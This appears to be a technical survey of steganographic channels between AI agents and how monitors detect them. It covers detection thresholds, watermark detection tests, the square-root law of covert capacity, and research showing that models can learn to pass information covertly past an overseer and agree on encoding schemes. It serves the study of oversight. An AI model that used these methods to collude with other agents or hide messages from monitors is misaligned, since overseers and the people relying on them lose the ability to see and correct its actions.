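A monitor that tries a million candidate keys has a million chances to find an accidental match in text with no hidden signal. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.1 percent, it must limit the chance of a false alarm on each trial to one in a billion. That raises the threshold from 3.09 standard deviations to 6.00, and the required length from 15,000 tokens to about 42,000. The length grows only roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates because the tails of the normal distribution thin out so quickly.

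| Candidate keys | Threshold (standard deviations) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 15,000 |
| 1 million | 6.0 | 42,000 |
| 1 billion | 7.0 | 55,000 |
| 3.4 × 10³⁸ (every 128-bit key) | 13.6 | 176,000 |

Trying every possible key would take too much computing time. Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, points out that checking a text against m keys multiplies both the false positive rate and the running time by m. Using more text offsets the extra false positives but not the extra time. A billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 billion years to test every 128-bit key.

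A signal is statistically detectable if some test could find it, however long the test took to run, and computationally detectable if a test could find it in a practical amount of time. When a 128-bit key generates the splits, 176,000 tokens are enough to make the signal statistically detectable, but a monitor with ordinary computers still needs 32 million as long as the splits look random to outsiders. If the agents instead shared a truly random list as long as their whole correspondence, there would be no short key to search for, and a monitor would need 32 million tokens even with unlimited computing power.

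A monitor's chances depend heavily on where the key came from. In *Steganography Security*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2018) apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. They conclude that once the outputs are indistinguishable from honest ones, an attacker (here, the monitor) can only use brute-force search, and security depends only on the number of possible keys. They also warn against counting details of the method as part of the key. Hiding those details adds little protection, since a monitor testing a million keys would need 42,000 tokens if it knew the method and 55,000 if it had to try every key with each of a thousand variants. If the agents built their key from something both could see, such as the tender number or the date, the monitor would have very few keys to try.

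### Messages that leave the distribution unchanged

The fresh split leaves a trace because its average differs slightly from the honest distribution. A sender with enough control over its random choices can avoid this by using the key to determine outcomes without changing their probabilities. For example, if the secret list decides every coin toss and the agents drew up the list at random, the coin is perfectly fair to anyone without the list, while the partner sees a perfect match. With one list for "yes" and another for "no", the partner can read an answer by checking which list the tosses match.

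Cachin calls a system perfectly secure if the relative entropy between honest and message-carrying text is zero, and ε-secure if it is at most ε. By Pinsker's inequality, if ε is 0.0001, a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. The ε has to cover everything the agents write, so a fixed leak per token, however small, will eventually exceed it. Perfect security must hold even against a monitor with unlimited computing power. A short key generally cannot provide this for long messages, because such a monitor could try every key.

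*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) therefore requires security only against wardens that can finish their calculations in a reasonable time. Such a warden can still draw as many honest messages as it likes, and can even choose the secrets that Alice has to hide. It must then decide whether a source is hiding those secrets or ignoring them and writing honestly. Its "advantage" is its power (the chance that it reports hiding when the source is hiding the secrets) minus its false-positive rate (the chance that it reports hiding when the source is honest).

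Hopper and colleagues proved that, for a suitable scheme, this advantage is no larger than an adversary with slightly more computing time could achieve in telling a keyed pseudorandom function from a truly random one, a standard problem in cryptography. A monitor that could detect the messages could therefore be used to break the pseudorandom function. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, and most of modern cryptography already assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

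The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Alice and Bob share a secret key, and in the basic version they also keep a counter in step.
- However the conversation has gone so far, no possible next block of the channel has a probability of one half or more. In the running example a single token fails this test, but a block of two tokens just passes, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.
- Alice can draw as many independent samples as she needs of what an honest sender would say next.

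Hopper and colleagues describe the sampling as the weakest point of their constructions. A person asked for two independent versions of the next sentence will probably let the first influence the second, and a real warden could exploit that. A language model fits the sampling assumption far better, because its software computes the next-token probabilities directly and can draw from them repeatedly. The constructions also require the timing of messages to match honest behaviour.

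A proof of this kind is also only as strong as the cryptography it relies on. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a family of codes used in some watermarks for generative models. They used a meet-in-the-middle attack, which shortens a search by splitting it into two halves.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) extended the idea to language models. Its watermark shows only that a text came from the model. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the marked model from the original, even if the tester can send any prompts and choose each one based on earlier answers. This guarantee also depends on one-way functions. The key must stay secret because anyone who can run the detector can detect the watermark.

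Christ and colleagues also prove that a response must contain enough randomness to carry a mark, measured by its empirical entropy, −log₂ of the probability that the model would give exactly that response. If the model always answers a prompt in the same way, any change would show. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that on a deterministic model, a watermark that leaves the distribution unchanged has zero power even with the key. A response with only a little randomness is also unsafe to mark, because it will recur when people repeat the prompt. In the design by Christ and colleagues, marking starts only after the response has accumulated roughly as many bits of randomness as the key has. At the 0.3 bits per token that Yang and colleagues found on mathematics questions, a 128-bit key would delay marking by about 430 tokens. A watermark of this type therefore can't mark short, predictable answers.

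Zamir extended the design to carry a message, and showed that the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to the length of the response. The limit is the empirical entropy, which averages 1.9 bits per token in the running example. The nudge of 0.05 carried one bit per 7,600 tokens. A sender that controls its own random draws can therefore send far more than one that only nudges its word choices, and leave less evidence. Whoever runs the sampling software usually controls those draws, and in many deployments that is the operator, not the model.

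Conversely, *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) notes that a scheme that distorts the output distribution is detectable. It lists several well-known watermarks that are detectable, including those of Kirchenbauer and colleagues and of Kuditipudi and colleagues. "Detectable" here allows the observer a very large number of queries, so a faint nudge could still go unnoticed for 32 million tokens.

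### Reused keys and repeated prompts

A monitor without the key can detect the watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues, but only by comparing several answers, because the watermark leaves the distribution of any single answer unchanged. It replaces the model's fresh random numbers with a secret sequence and starts each answer at a random point in that sequence, so a sequence with 256 starting points can produce at most 256 different answers to the same prompt.

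*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test that needs only prompts and replies. The researchers asked for 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long. An unmarked model should give 1,000 different texts. By their formula, a marked model gives about 251 different texts if the key has 256 entries, and about 791 if it has 2,048. On three open models, the typical p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme without a watermark) was below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the shorter key and below two in a million for the longer one. Each test used 50,000 tokens, which would cost about 30 cents at a commercial model's prices.

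The green-list design of Kirchenbauer and colleagues needs a different approach. Its split depends on the preceding tokens, so repeating the context repeats the split. Gloaguen and colleagues had models complete a sentence with one of four fruits. The text to be completed began with one of ten phrases, such as "I bought", and ended with a repeated digit, chosen from nine. A model may favor mangoes after "I bought" and peaches after "I ate", but without a watermark, changing the digit from 3 to 7 should have little effect on its choice. With a green-list watermark, the digits set the split, so changing them shifts the choice in the same direction whatever the opening phrase. With 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations, the test gave typical p-values of 0.02 or less for every green-list watermark in the main experiments, and did not flag unmarked models or other types of watermark.

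Repeating a context in this way removes the protection that a fresh split provides. If a monitor could make the step in the running example recur with the same split each time, the term in δ would no longer average out. The monitor could then detect the nudge with about 28,000 draws, as in the 11-word case above, instead of 32 million.

Some designs avoid reuse by switching the watermark off when a context repeats. Gloaguen and colleagues detected these too, by comparing 75 answers given while the context was new with 75 given after it had been used. They found no sign of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose providers had not said they used one. Their tests don't cover the undetectable design of Christ and colleagues, which was not yet practical. A simplified variant was harder to detect, but its watermark was also weaker.

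A monitor that only reads the agents' messages cannot do any of this. The platform would have to send an agent the same request many times, and the agent would have to keep using the same key to signal in its answers.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* shows how easily the method fails outside the laboratory. It applied the fruit test to Claude Fable 5.1, whose provider states that its text carries a version of the SynthID-Text watermark. Ten versions of the test found nothing, although the same method detected a watermark in a small open model with similar numbers of samples. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves repeated contexts unmarked. If the software counts the prompt as part of the history, copying the digits from the prompt turns the watermark off at the word the test measures. Counting the prompt this way on the open model hid the watermark from the test, and no number of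 extra samples would have revealed it.

A redesigned test had the model write out a forty-digit number and then choose a fruit. The share of Fable's answers naming one fruit now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number's final digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two related models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance. An unmarked open model also varied by 59 points, apparently because of its own bias toward certain digits.

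The strongest evidence came later, when the provider listed the two related models as watermarked too. On identical prompts, the swing in one of them, Sonnet 5, rose from 12 points to 47, and its preferences across the nine digits closely followed Fable's. The other, Haiku 4.5, still showed nothing. The audit concludes that comparing the same model with and without the watermark is more informative than comparing it with a similar model. But an overseer of colluding agents will rarely have a sample from before the collusion that it knows to be clean.

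Ordinary use can create the repetition without any special prompts. Applications often sample many responses to one question and keep the best or the most common answer. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin et al., 2026) shows that deployed watermarks avoid reusing a context within a response but not across responses. When every response opens with the same template, as is common in business correspondence, they all reach the answer with the same context and therefore the same keyed randomness. The answers are then no longer independent, and an observer can in principle measure this.

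### Traces of finite precision

Proofs of perfect hiding assume exact probabilities, but computers round them. A scheme that picks tokens by dividing up a range of whole numbers cannot represent very small probabilities accurately, so it produces the rarest tokens too seldom or too often. Other schemes deliberately depart from the honest distribution. Jiang (2026) notes in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* that filtering out tokens the receiver might misread changes the distribution that the security proof depends on.

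The errors are tiny, so finding them requires pooling a lot of text. In *STEALTH*, Fleshman (2026) ran a series of such tests on a scheme with a security proof, using news comments from three families of open models. For comparison, the tests also included honest comments and a deliberately crude scheme that rounded probabilities to 12 bits.

Classifiers that saw only the text were close to useless. On the proven scheme, the best of them had an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random message-carrying comment above a random honest one) between 0.49 and 0.51. It did little better on the crude scheme, at 0.52 to 0.59, so its failure on the proven scheme is almost no evidence that the scheme is hard to detect. A detector that could look up each token's probability under the sender's model reached 0.67 on the crude scheme but stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 on the proven one.

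The most sensitive test, which Cao, Wang and Hu devised earlier in 2026, counts extremely improbable tokens and compares the count with the number expected from the model's probabilities. Fleshman applied it to about 880,000 tokens of honest text and about 880,000 tokens of text from the proven scheme. The table gives the results in standard deviations. A positive score means fewer improbable tokens than expected, and a negative score means more.

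| Text | Tokens rarer than 1 in 65,000 | Rarer than 1 in 17 million | Rarer than 1 in 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven scheme | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Honest text, standard sampling software | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Older scheme, 32-bit rounding | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Older scheme, 16-bit rounding | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Older scheme, 12-bit rounding | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The test detected the 12-bit scheme in every column and the 16-bit scheme among the rarest tokens. It found nothing in the proven scheme, but its power is limited because honest text of this length should contain only about 74 tokens from the middle column and fewer than two from the last. Even a sampler that never produced a token from the rarest group would score only 1.3.

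The honest text, however, failed with a score of 6.4, which chance alone would produce less than once in a billion tests. The cause was a rounding flaw that makes widely used sampling software draw the rarest tokens less often than it should. A platform that treated every such departure as a sign of collusion would have accused honest agents.

Number format can also leave a trace. Some older schemes work reliably only if both agents run their models in an unusually precise 64-bit format. Fleshman found that a warden with two copies of the model, one in that format and one in the usual 16-bit format, could tell which format had been used to write the comments by comparing the probabilities each copy assigned to them and adding up the evidence. Use of the unusual format would be a reason to look more closely at a pair of agents, but not proof that they had sent a hidden message.

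A monitor's honest baseline is also less accurate if it is computed on different hardware from the agents'. When Fleshman ran the same models on two types of graphics processor, the total variation between their next-token distributions was 0.8 to 1.4 percent per token. For a monitor without the key, the nudge in the running example changes the distribution by 0.035 percent, so the hardware error is more than 20 times larger than the effect the monitor is looking for. Some of this error should average out over a long text, because differences between processors need not shift the probabilities in the same direction at every step.

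## How the hidden message can grow with the amount of text

The monitor will eventually detect a sender that keeps its nudge at 0.05, even if the sender uses a fresh split at every step. In the running example, the monitor's best test has a power of about 1 percent after a million tokens, 25 percent after 10 million and 90 percent after 32 million. To stay hidden over more text, the sender has to use a smaller nudge, which carries less information per token. The total message can still grow, but only in proportion to the square root of the amount of text.

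### Deriving the square root law

After n tokens, the monitor's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to n·δ⁴. To hold the monitor's power constant, the sender must hold n·δ⁴ constant, so

δ ∝ n^(−1/4)

The number of bits the partner can read is proportional to n·δ². Since δ² now shrinks as 1/√n,

bits ∝ n · (1/√n) = √n

With a hundred times as much text, a sender can therefore hide a message ten times as long, at a tenth of the rate per token. The table applies this to the running example, for a sender that accepts a 1 percent chance of detection by a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

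| Length of the whole correspondence | Largest safe nudge | Bits sent | Tokens per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.16 | 13 | 770 |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 130 | 7,700 |
| 100 million | 0.016 | 1,300 | 77,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.005 | 13,000 | 770,000 |

Taking more risk helps the sender only modestly. Even a sender that accepted a 90 percent chance of detection could send less than six times as many bits. The partner in the example reads one bit at a time. An ideal error-correcting code would get about seven times as many bits through, but the message's length would still grow as √n.

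The limit applies to the correspondence as a whole. A sender that uses up its allowance in the first million tokens does not get the same allowance again for the second million, because the monitor can analyze both together.

The law depends on the monitor's evidence per token scaling with the square of the information per token, so that halving the information cuts the evidence to a quarter. This holds for a fresh split of the vocabulary, where the information is proportional to δ² and the evidence to δ⁴. With one fixed split, both are proportional to δ². Making the nudge fainter then slows the partner and the monitor equally, so roughly the same number of bits gets through before detection.

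### The theorem for noisy channels

Bash and colleagues proved the square-root law for radio. Alice sends n pulses, and Bob and the warden each receive them with random noise added. If Alice and Bob share a long enough secret, and Alice knows a minimum level for the noise in the warden's receiver, she can send a number of bits proportional to √n with as few decoding errors as she likes. The warden's chance of detecting her with any test stays within any chosen margin ε of that test's false-positive rate. If she doesn't know a minimum noise level, her message has to grow slightly more slowly than √n. If her message grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the warden detects her with near certainty or Bob cannot decode reliably, however long their shared secret is.

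To show that √n is possible, Bash and colleagues have Alice send pulses of strength +a or −a in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the secret. The warden sees noise that shifts up half the time and down half the time, so its average stays the same and only its spread increases slightly. When they expanded the relative entropy in powers of a, every term below the fourth was zero, which leaves, for each pulse,

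D ≈ a⁴ / (4σ⁴)

where σ is the standard deviation of the warden's noise. The fourth power has the same origin as δ⁴ in the text example, since in both cases the random signs cancel the larger effect. Adding up the relative entropy over n pulses and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

TV ≤ √(nD / 2) = (a² / σ²) · √(n / 8)

Alice keeps this below ε by making a² proportional to 1/√n. Bob's information is proportional to n·a², so it grows as √n.

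The other half of the proof needs only a simple warden, who measures the average power of what he receives and knows nothing about Alice's code. Pulses with a tenth of the noise's amplitude raise the average power by 1 percent. Over 10,000 pulses, chance shifts the average by about 1.4 percent, so the increase does not stand out. Over a million pulses, chance variation falls to 0.14 percent and the increase is seven standard deviations. To avoid detection by this warden, Alice has to let her power fall at least as fast as 1/√n in some fixed share of her possible transmissions. Those transmissions can carry only about √n bits to Bob. Fano's inequality, which relates a receiver's error rate to its remaining uncertainty, then implies that he must make errors if the message is longer. Repeating the message does not overcome the limit, because the average number of bits that arrive undetected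 still grows only as √n.

A monitor of AI agents usually reads the same tokens as the partner. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) derives the exact limit for the equivalent radio case, where the warden receives whatever Bob receives. If the relative entropy of the whole transmission is at most D, Alice can send about 1.44·√(nD) bits in n pulses, whatever the noise level. With D at 0.02, which keeps the warden's detection rate within 10 percentage points of his false-positive rate, a million pulses can carry about 200 bits.

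The square root law also applies to spread-spectrum radio. Extra bandwidth has the same effect as extra time, so a signal spread over a hundred times the bandwidth can carry a hidden message ten times as long. Korzhik, Morales-Luna and Nebaeva (2012) proved a square root law for messages hidden in other material by spread-spectrum methods, and noted that they had published a version of it in 2005.

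The secret that Alice and Bob share can be much longer than the message. In one version of the proof by Bash and colleagues, they need a secret random bit for every pulse. If they secretly agree to use only some of the pulses, they need only about √n·log n bits. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, reports that for messages hidden in images, the key must grow at least in proportion to the message for the law to hold. These requirements hold only against a warden with enough computing power to try every key.

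### Origins in image steganography

Researchers who hid messages in digital images suspected the law long before anyone proved it for radio. In 1996 the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that the more material a warden sees, the better he can estimate its statistics, so the safe rate of hiding "might even tend to zero". *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) quotes this as an early statement of the idea. Andrew Ker found signs of it in experiments in 2004, conjectured a square root law in 2005 and published a first proof in 2006.

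Ker studied batch steganography, in which a sender spreads one message over N images. The warden responds with pooled steganalysis, running a detector on every image and combining the results into a single decision about the batch. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) restates Ker's theorem. If the message grows faster than √N, some pooled detector becomes almost perfect as N increases. If it grows more slowly and the sender spreads it evenly, every pooled detector ends up close to guessing. The theorem assumes that the images are statistically alike and that both sides know how many there are. It proves that a good pooling method exists, but in 2010 Ker still listed finding one as an open practical problem.

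Filler gives a short proof for a single file. The file consists of n independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability p. The sender overwrites a share β of them with message bits, which equal 1 with a different probability, q. The relative entropy is then approximately

D ≈ n·β²·(p − q)² / [2p(1 − p)]

To keep D fixed, the sender must shrink β in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of overwritten bits, nβ, grows in proportion to √n. If p is 0.6, q is 0.5 and the file has a million bits, the sender can overwrite about 980 of them before D reaches 0.02.

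Neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other, so the images are not strings of independent bits. Filler, Ker and Jessica Fridrich therefore extended the proof in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*. A Markov chain is a sequence in which each element depends only on the one before it. The proof assumes that any value can follow any other, that the sender alters each element independently, and that the hiding method is not perfect. A detectable method whose β² term is zero could be an exception to the law, and the main difficulty is ruling this out. They showed that, under these assumptions, the term is zero only for perfectly hidden messages. Vlasov reports that a later proof covers a wider class, Markov random fields. A language model's next token can depend on thousands of earlier ones, so the Markov-chain theorem does not apply directly to its text.

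### Tests on real images

In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich tested three hiding methods against four detectors, across many message and image sizes, and found close agreement with the law. Filler gives the numbers for one method that hides messages in JPEG files. For each image size, the researchers searched for the longest message that kept the detector's error rate, the average of its false alarm and miss rates, at a fixed level. The images ranged from roughly 16,000 to 250,000 usable values (n). The longest message grew as n^0.532 at an error rate of 10 percent and as n^0.535 at 25 percent. The law predicts an exponent of 0.5, while growth in proportion to image size would give an exponent of 1.

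Vlasov repeated the test a decade later with newer hiding and detection methods. The test used two sets of photographs, one of 9,539 from a single camera, cropped to ten sizes of up to 7 million pixels, and one of 10,000 from seven cameras. As the images grew, a message of fixed length became harder to detect, and one whose length was proportional to the number of pixels, N, became easier to detect. The detector's accuracy stayed roughly constant when the message grew as √N, and varied slightly less when it grew as √N·log N.

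The law describes the best possible detector, but these experiments could only use the best ones available. Cropping also changes what an image shows, so the larger and smaller versions may have differed in more than size. Still, two generations of methods gave similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one detector.

### The extra factor of log n

The additional log n that Vlasov observed has a theoretical explanation. Someone who edits a finished image can send information through the choice of which pixels to change, as well as through their new values. If the sender changes 1,000 pixels in an image of a million, there are about 2^11,400 ways to choose them, so the choice can convey about 11,400 bits, or 11 bits per change. In an image of 100 million pixels, the choice of 10,000 pixels can convey about 147,000 bits, so 10 times as many changes convey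 about 13 times as many bits. Standard codes let the receiver recover the message without seeing the original image.

This works only if the receiver gets every pixel exactly as the sender left it. Bash and colleagues explain that noise between Alice and Bob removes the extra factor, because Alice has to use her signal to correct errors. In the running example, the model's own randomness acts as noise, because the partner reads every token correctly but does not know which tokens the model would have drawn without the nudge. An agent that wrote an honest draft and then replaced a few words would be closer to the image case and might gain the extra factor.

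### When the message can grow in proportion to the text

The square root law does not hold for every channel. Wang and colleagues considered a sender who transmits an "off" signal when there is no message and other signals when there is one. They found that the message can grow in proportion to n if some mixture of the other signals looks exactly like "off" to the warden, and only as √n otherwise.

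Suppose the sender can transmit −1 or +1, noise flips one signal in ten, and a receiver gets −1 or +1 with equal probability when the transmitter is off. If the sender uses −1 and +1 equally often, the received signals have the same distribution as when the transmitter is off. The sender can therefore transmit about 0.53 bits per signal indefinitely, the same rate as if nobody were watching. Now suppose the only signals are 0 and 1, and "off" means sending 0. Noise turns some 0s into 1s, but sending 1s makes them more frequent than noise alone would, and the sender has no other signal to offset this. If it sends 1s at any constant rate, the relative entropy grows with every signal until the warden notices.

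A language model that isn't signalling still draws tokens at random from its honest distribution, and these draws serve as the "off" signal. The simple nudge meets the condition at steps where the options are equally likely, but at other steps its average differs slightly from the honest distribution. An agent that knows its exact probabilities and controls its own random draws can meet the condition at every step by leaving the distribution unchanged. Its message can then grow in proportion to the length of the text, up to 1.9 bits per token in the running example.

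*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* considered perfect hiding unlikely in complex material such as digital media, because neither the sender nor the warden knows its distribution exactly. Much later, *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) still described the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods. Language models weaken this reason to doubt perfect hiding in the case of text, because the software that runs them computes the distribution at every step.

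The exception holds only if the agent's own distribution is also the monitor's honest baseline. An agent that imitates a human negotiator or a different model has only an estimate of that source's distribution, and errors in the estimate affect every token, including those that carry no message. Suppose the error at each token is as large as the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51 percent of the time. A monitor that knew the true distribution would have a 90 percent chance of detecting the imitation after about 48,000 tokens. The square root law describes an agent that starts from honest draws and changes them only as much as its message requires. An imitating agent does worse than the law allows, because making its signal fainter does not improve its imitation.

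The sender can also change the "off" state. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work in which the sender transmits meaningless signals whenever it has no message, so idle periods look the same as busy ones. A platform that learned its baseline from such an agent's past messages would be comparing one period of signalling with another.

### A year of logs

Suppose two procurement agents exchange 5,000 tokens a day, or about 1.8 million a year. The platform keeps every message and knows the agents' honest probabilities exactly. If the sender uses the simple nudge and accepts a 1 percent chance of detection, it can send about 180 bits over the year. If the platform keeps the logs for two years, the limit rises only to about 250 bits, and the sender has to plan for both years from the start.

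Keeping the logs does little good if the monitor never tests them together. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, observed that detectors typically examined each image in a series of emails separately and raised an alarm if any one looked suspicious. A platform that tested each month on its own and then deleted the logs would give the sender a new allowance every month, for a total of about 610 bits a year. Its monthly tests would have an 11 percent chance of flagging such a sender at least once during the year, but they would also flag 1.2 percent of honest pairs. One pooled test of the full year would have a 33 percent chance of flagging the same sender and would flag only 0.1 percent of honest pairs.

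The platform could probably detect the agent with the imperfect imitation within about ten days, so it would not need a year of logs. If an agent matches its honest distribution exactly, a year of logs is no better than a day's for detecting it. The pair could in principle exchange up to 3.5 million bits in that year without raising their risk of detection. The logs would become useful only if the platform later obtained the key and could read the messages.

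## How few bits coordination needs, and what models can send

An allowance of 180 bits a year would hold just 22 letters in an ordinary text file, but it is enough to fix tenders. One supplier's agent only has to tell the other whether to bid high on the next one, which takes a single bit. The table shows how much text different messages would need at the running example's rate of 7,600 tokens per bit, for a pair that exchanges 5,000 tokens a day.

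| Message | Bits | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid high or low on the next tender | 1 | 7,600 | 1.5 days |
| Which of eight tenders to leave to the partner | 3 | 23,000 | 5 days |
| A lowest price, out of 1,000 possible values | 10 | 76,000 | 15 days |
| A list of 100 such prices | 1,000 | 7.6 million | 4 years |
| A 2,000-word contract, compressed | about 20,000 | 150 million | 83 years |

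The first three messages fit easily within the year's allowance, but the last two far exceed it. If a sender stops after one bit, a monitor that lacks the key has almost nothing to find.

### When a limit on bits limits harm

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking the confidential data it works on. In his example, a customer gives private records to a program whose owner may see only the bill. The program could still encode something from the records in the amount of the bill. Lampson advised closing every such channel or, where that was impossible, reducing its capacity as far as possible while keeping the system useful.

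Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that reducing a channel's capacity gives much less protection when the program and its owner are strategic agents, each able to reason about how the other will read a signal. A faulty program leaks whatever happens to affect the bill, and ten arbitrary bits from a large file are unlikely to hurt anyone. But a strategic program can use those ten bits, or just one, to reveal the fact that would do the most damage, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

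The owner has to know which fact the bit refers to. Schroeder de Witt argues that both agents can often work this out without communicating, because one fact stands out to both of them. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. If the sender instead had to specify one of 1,000 possible facts, it would need about 10 more bits, or 76,000 tokens in the running example, which is ten times the text needed for a yes-or-no answer.

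Parts of this argument are old. The game theorist Robert Aumann's work of 1974 already implied that a small signal can select one of many possible joint outcomes, and researchers who study information leaks often weigh them by their value to an attacker. Schroeder de Witt makes a narrower point, that a correct bound on leaked bits does not by itself bound the harm. It does so only if at least one of these conditions holds:

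- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents share too little knowledge for a harmful fact to stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could send, meaning the average number of bits it takes to state that fact.

An overseer can't safely assume that a capable agent is not strategic, since planning and anticipating others are part of what makes it useful.

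Whether the agents share enough knowledge depends on the fact being sent. Both procurement agents know that the next bid matters, but the most damaging secret might be that one supplier's warehouse lease is about to lapse. A single bit can't convey this to an agent that doesn't know the lease is in question. The overseer can also use shared conventions: it can run a copy of the same model, ask it which fact a partner would most want to know, and guard that fact more closely. Schroeder de Witt expects growing capability to help colluding agents more than their overseers, but supports this with reasoning, not measurements.

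Reducing the capacity below one bit is very hard. By the formulas behind the square root law, a sender that accepts a 1 percent chance of detection could deliver one bit in roughly 60 tokens by using a much larger nudge, though the formulas are only approximate for nudges of that size. To keep the capacity below one bit, the platform would have to limit the pair to about one message in total.

A channel can still do some harm when its capacity is below the entropy of the sensitive fact. A leak of 0.08 bits about a fifty-fifty fact can let the partner guess it correctly 67 percent of the time, and 0.08 bits is the full entropy of a fact true of one customer in a hundred. Schroeder de Witt therefore concludes that bounding the harm would require a channel that carries almost no information about the sensitive fact.

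A limit on bits works much better when the harm is spread over many bits. A rival gains little from one price out of a hundred, so a sender that needs four years to pass on the full list poses little threat. This protection disappears if the sender controls its own random draws. At 1.9 bits per token, it could send the whole contract in about 10,500 tokens, or two days of correspondence.

Long-running collusion doesn't necessarily need many bits either. If both agents already know what it means to take turns at winning, one bit can start the arrangement, with no further messages. A year of taking turns would leave a pattern in the bids, though, which an overseer could find without reading any messages. Schroeder de Witt notes that watching for such effects helps only if they become visible in time to prevent the harm. An overseer may notice a bidding ring in time, but a leaked medical diagnosis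 has already done its damage when someone notices the consequences.

### Collusion as a by-product of training

Schroeder de Witt's argument assumes that the agents have a working channel. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that models can develop one without anyone intending it. The researchers used two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards by trial and error. One changed the models' weights, and the other changed only their instructions, improving them from one attempt to the next.

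In one task, the data had biased labels, so the models earned more reward if one passed sensitive demographic information to the other. With an overseer present, the models came to pass it covertly under both kinds of learning, though no one had told them to hide anything. Motwani and colleagues had warned that covert communication could arise this way.

Mathew and colleagues then tested two standard countermeasures, an overseer that reads the outputs and a model that paraphrases every message. Neither fully prevented the hidden communication. In the earlier watermark test, by contrast, a GPT-5-mini paraphrase reduced the decoder to guessing. The results probably differ because the watermark depended on exact tokens, whereas the wording that Mathew and colleagues' models learned was often related in meaning to the hidden information, and that relation can survive a paraphrase.

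Motwani and colleagues proved that, under ideal paraphrasing, the hidden channel's capacity is at most the semantic entropy, which measures how much freedom the sender has in what it says, regardless of wording. If an honest agent could equally well offer any of eight delivery slots, the semantic entropy of that choice is 3 bits. Even ideal paraphrasing may therefore leave enough capacity for the one bit that a bidding ring needs. A platform could also change the content of messages, but without detailed knowledge of the task it would risk disrupting the agents' legitimate work.

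Mathew and colleagues showed that a bad reward can produce hidden communication, but their result is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary deployments. When they tested the countermeasures, a single learner wrote the strategies for both the sender and the receiver, so their schemes always matched, whereas agents from two competing suppliers would not share a learner.

### Agreeing on a scheme

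Two agents that have never exchanged a key have to settle on the same methods for hiding and reading a message, and on the same settings. In 2024 Motwani and colleagues measured how well GPT-4 could do this with a copy of itself, along with some related skills.

| Task for GPT-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Choose the same random whole number as a copy of itself | about 50% |
| Choose the same simple encoding scheme | about 56% |
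| Choose the same scheme, written as Python code | about 22% |
| Choose the same complex encoding scheme | about 16% |
| Encode and decode text in Base64, a common data format | 92% |
| Encode and decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter | 54% |
| Coordinate through hidden messages without the overseer noticing | about 26% |

Without tools, GPT-4 could not encrypt a message with a shared key, and in toy settings it could only sometimes state its own token probabilities. Sending and reading a thin signal well requires both skills. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk from then-current models. They also found that most of these skills improved with general capability, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

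If two copies of a model choose independently, they make the same choice with probability Σp², where p is now the probability of each possible scheme. An agreement rate of 56 percent could mean that GPT-4 chose one scheme 75 percent of the time and scattered its other choices widely. A rate of 16 percent would correspond to a favourite scheme chosen 40 percent of the time.

Agreement gets harder as a scheme involves more choices, because one mismatch can ruin the channel. If agents have a 70 percent chance of matching on each of five independent choices, they have only a 17 percent chance of matching on all five. Two agents that each draw a random 128-bit key without communicating will essentially never draw the same one. They could derive a key from something they both know, but a monitor could guess that key too.

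The pressure to agree therefore helps the overseer. If two copies of a model independently choose a scheme 56 percent of the time, a third copy, run by the overseer, will also choose it quite often. This holds only while the agents rely on their model's default choices. If they have access to the same files, have dealt with each other before or were both given a key by their developer, they share information that the overseer's copy lacks.

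In theory, two parties can also create a secret key without already sharing one. Schroeder de Witt cites cryptographic work in which they do this within an innocent-looking conversation, provided that their messages contain enough randomness and both use the same procedure. Agents that can verify each other's identity defeat a common kind of audit, in which an overseer poses as a partner to see whether an agent will collude.

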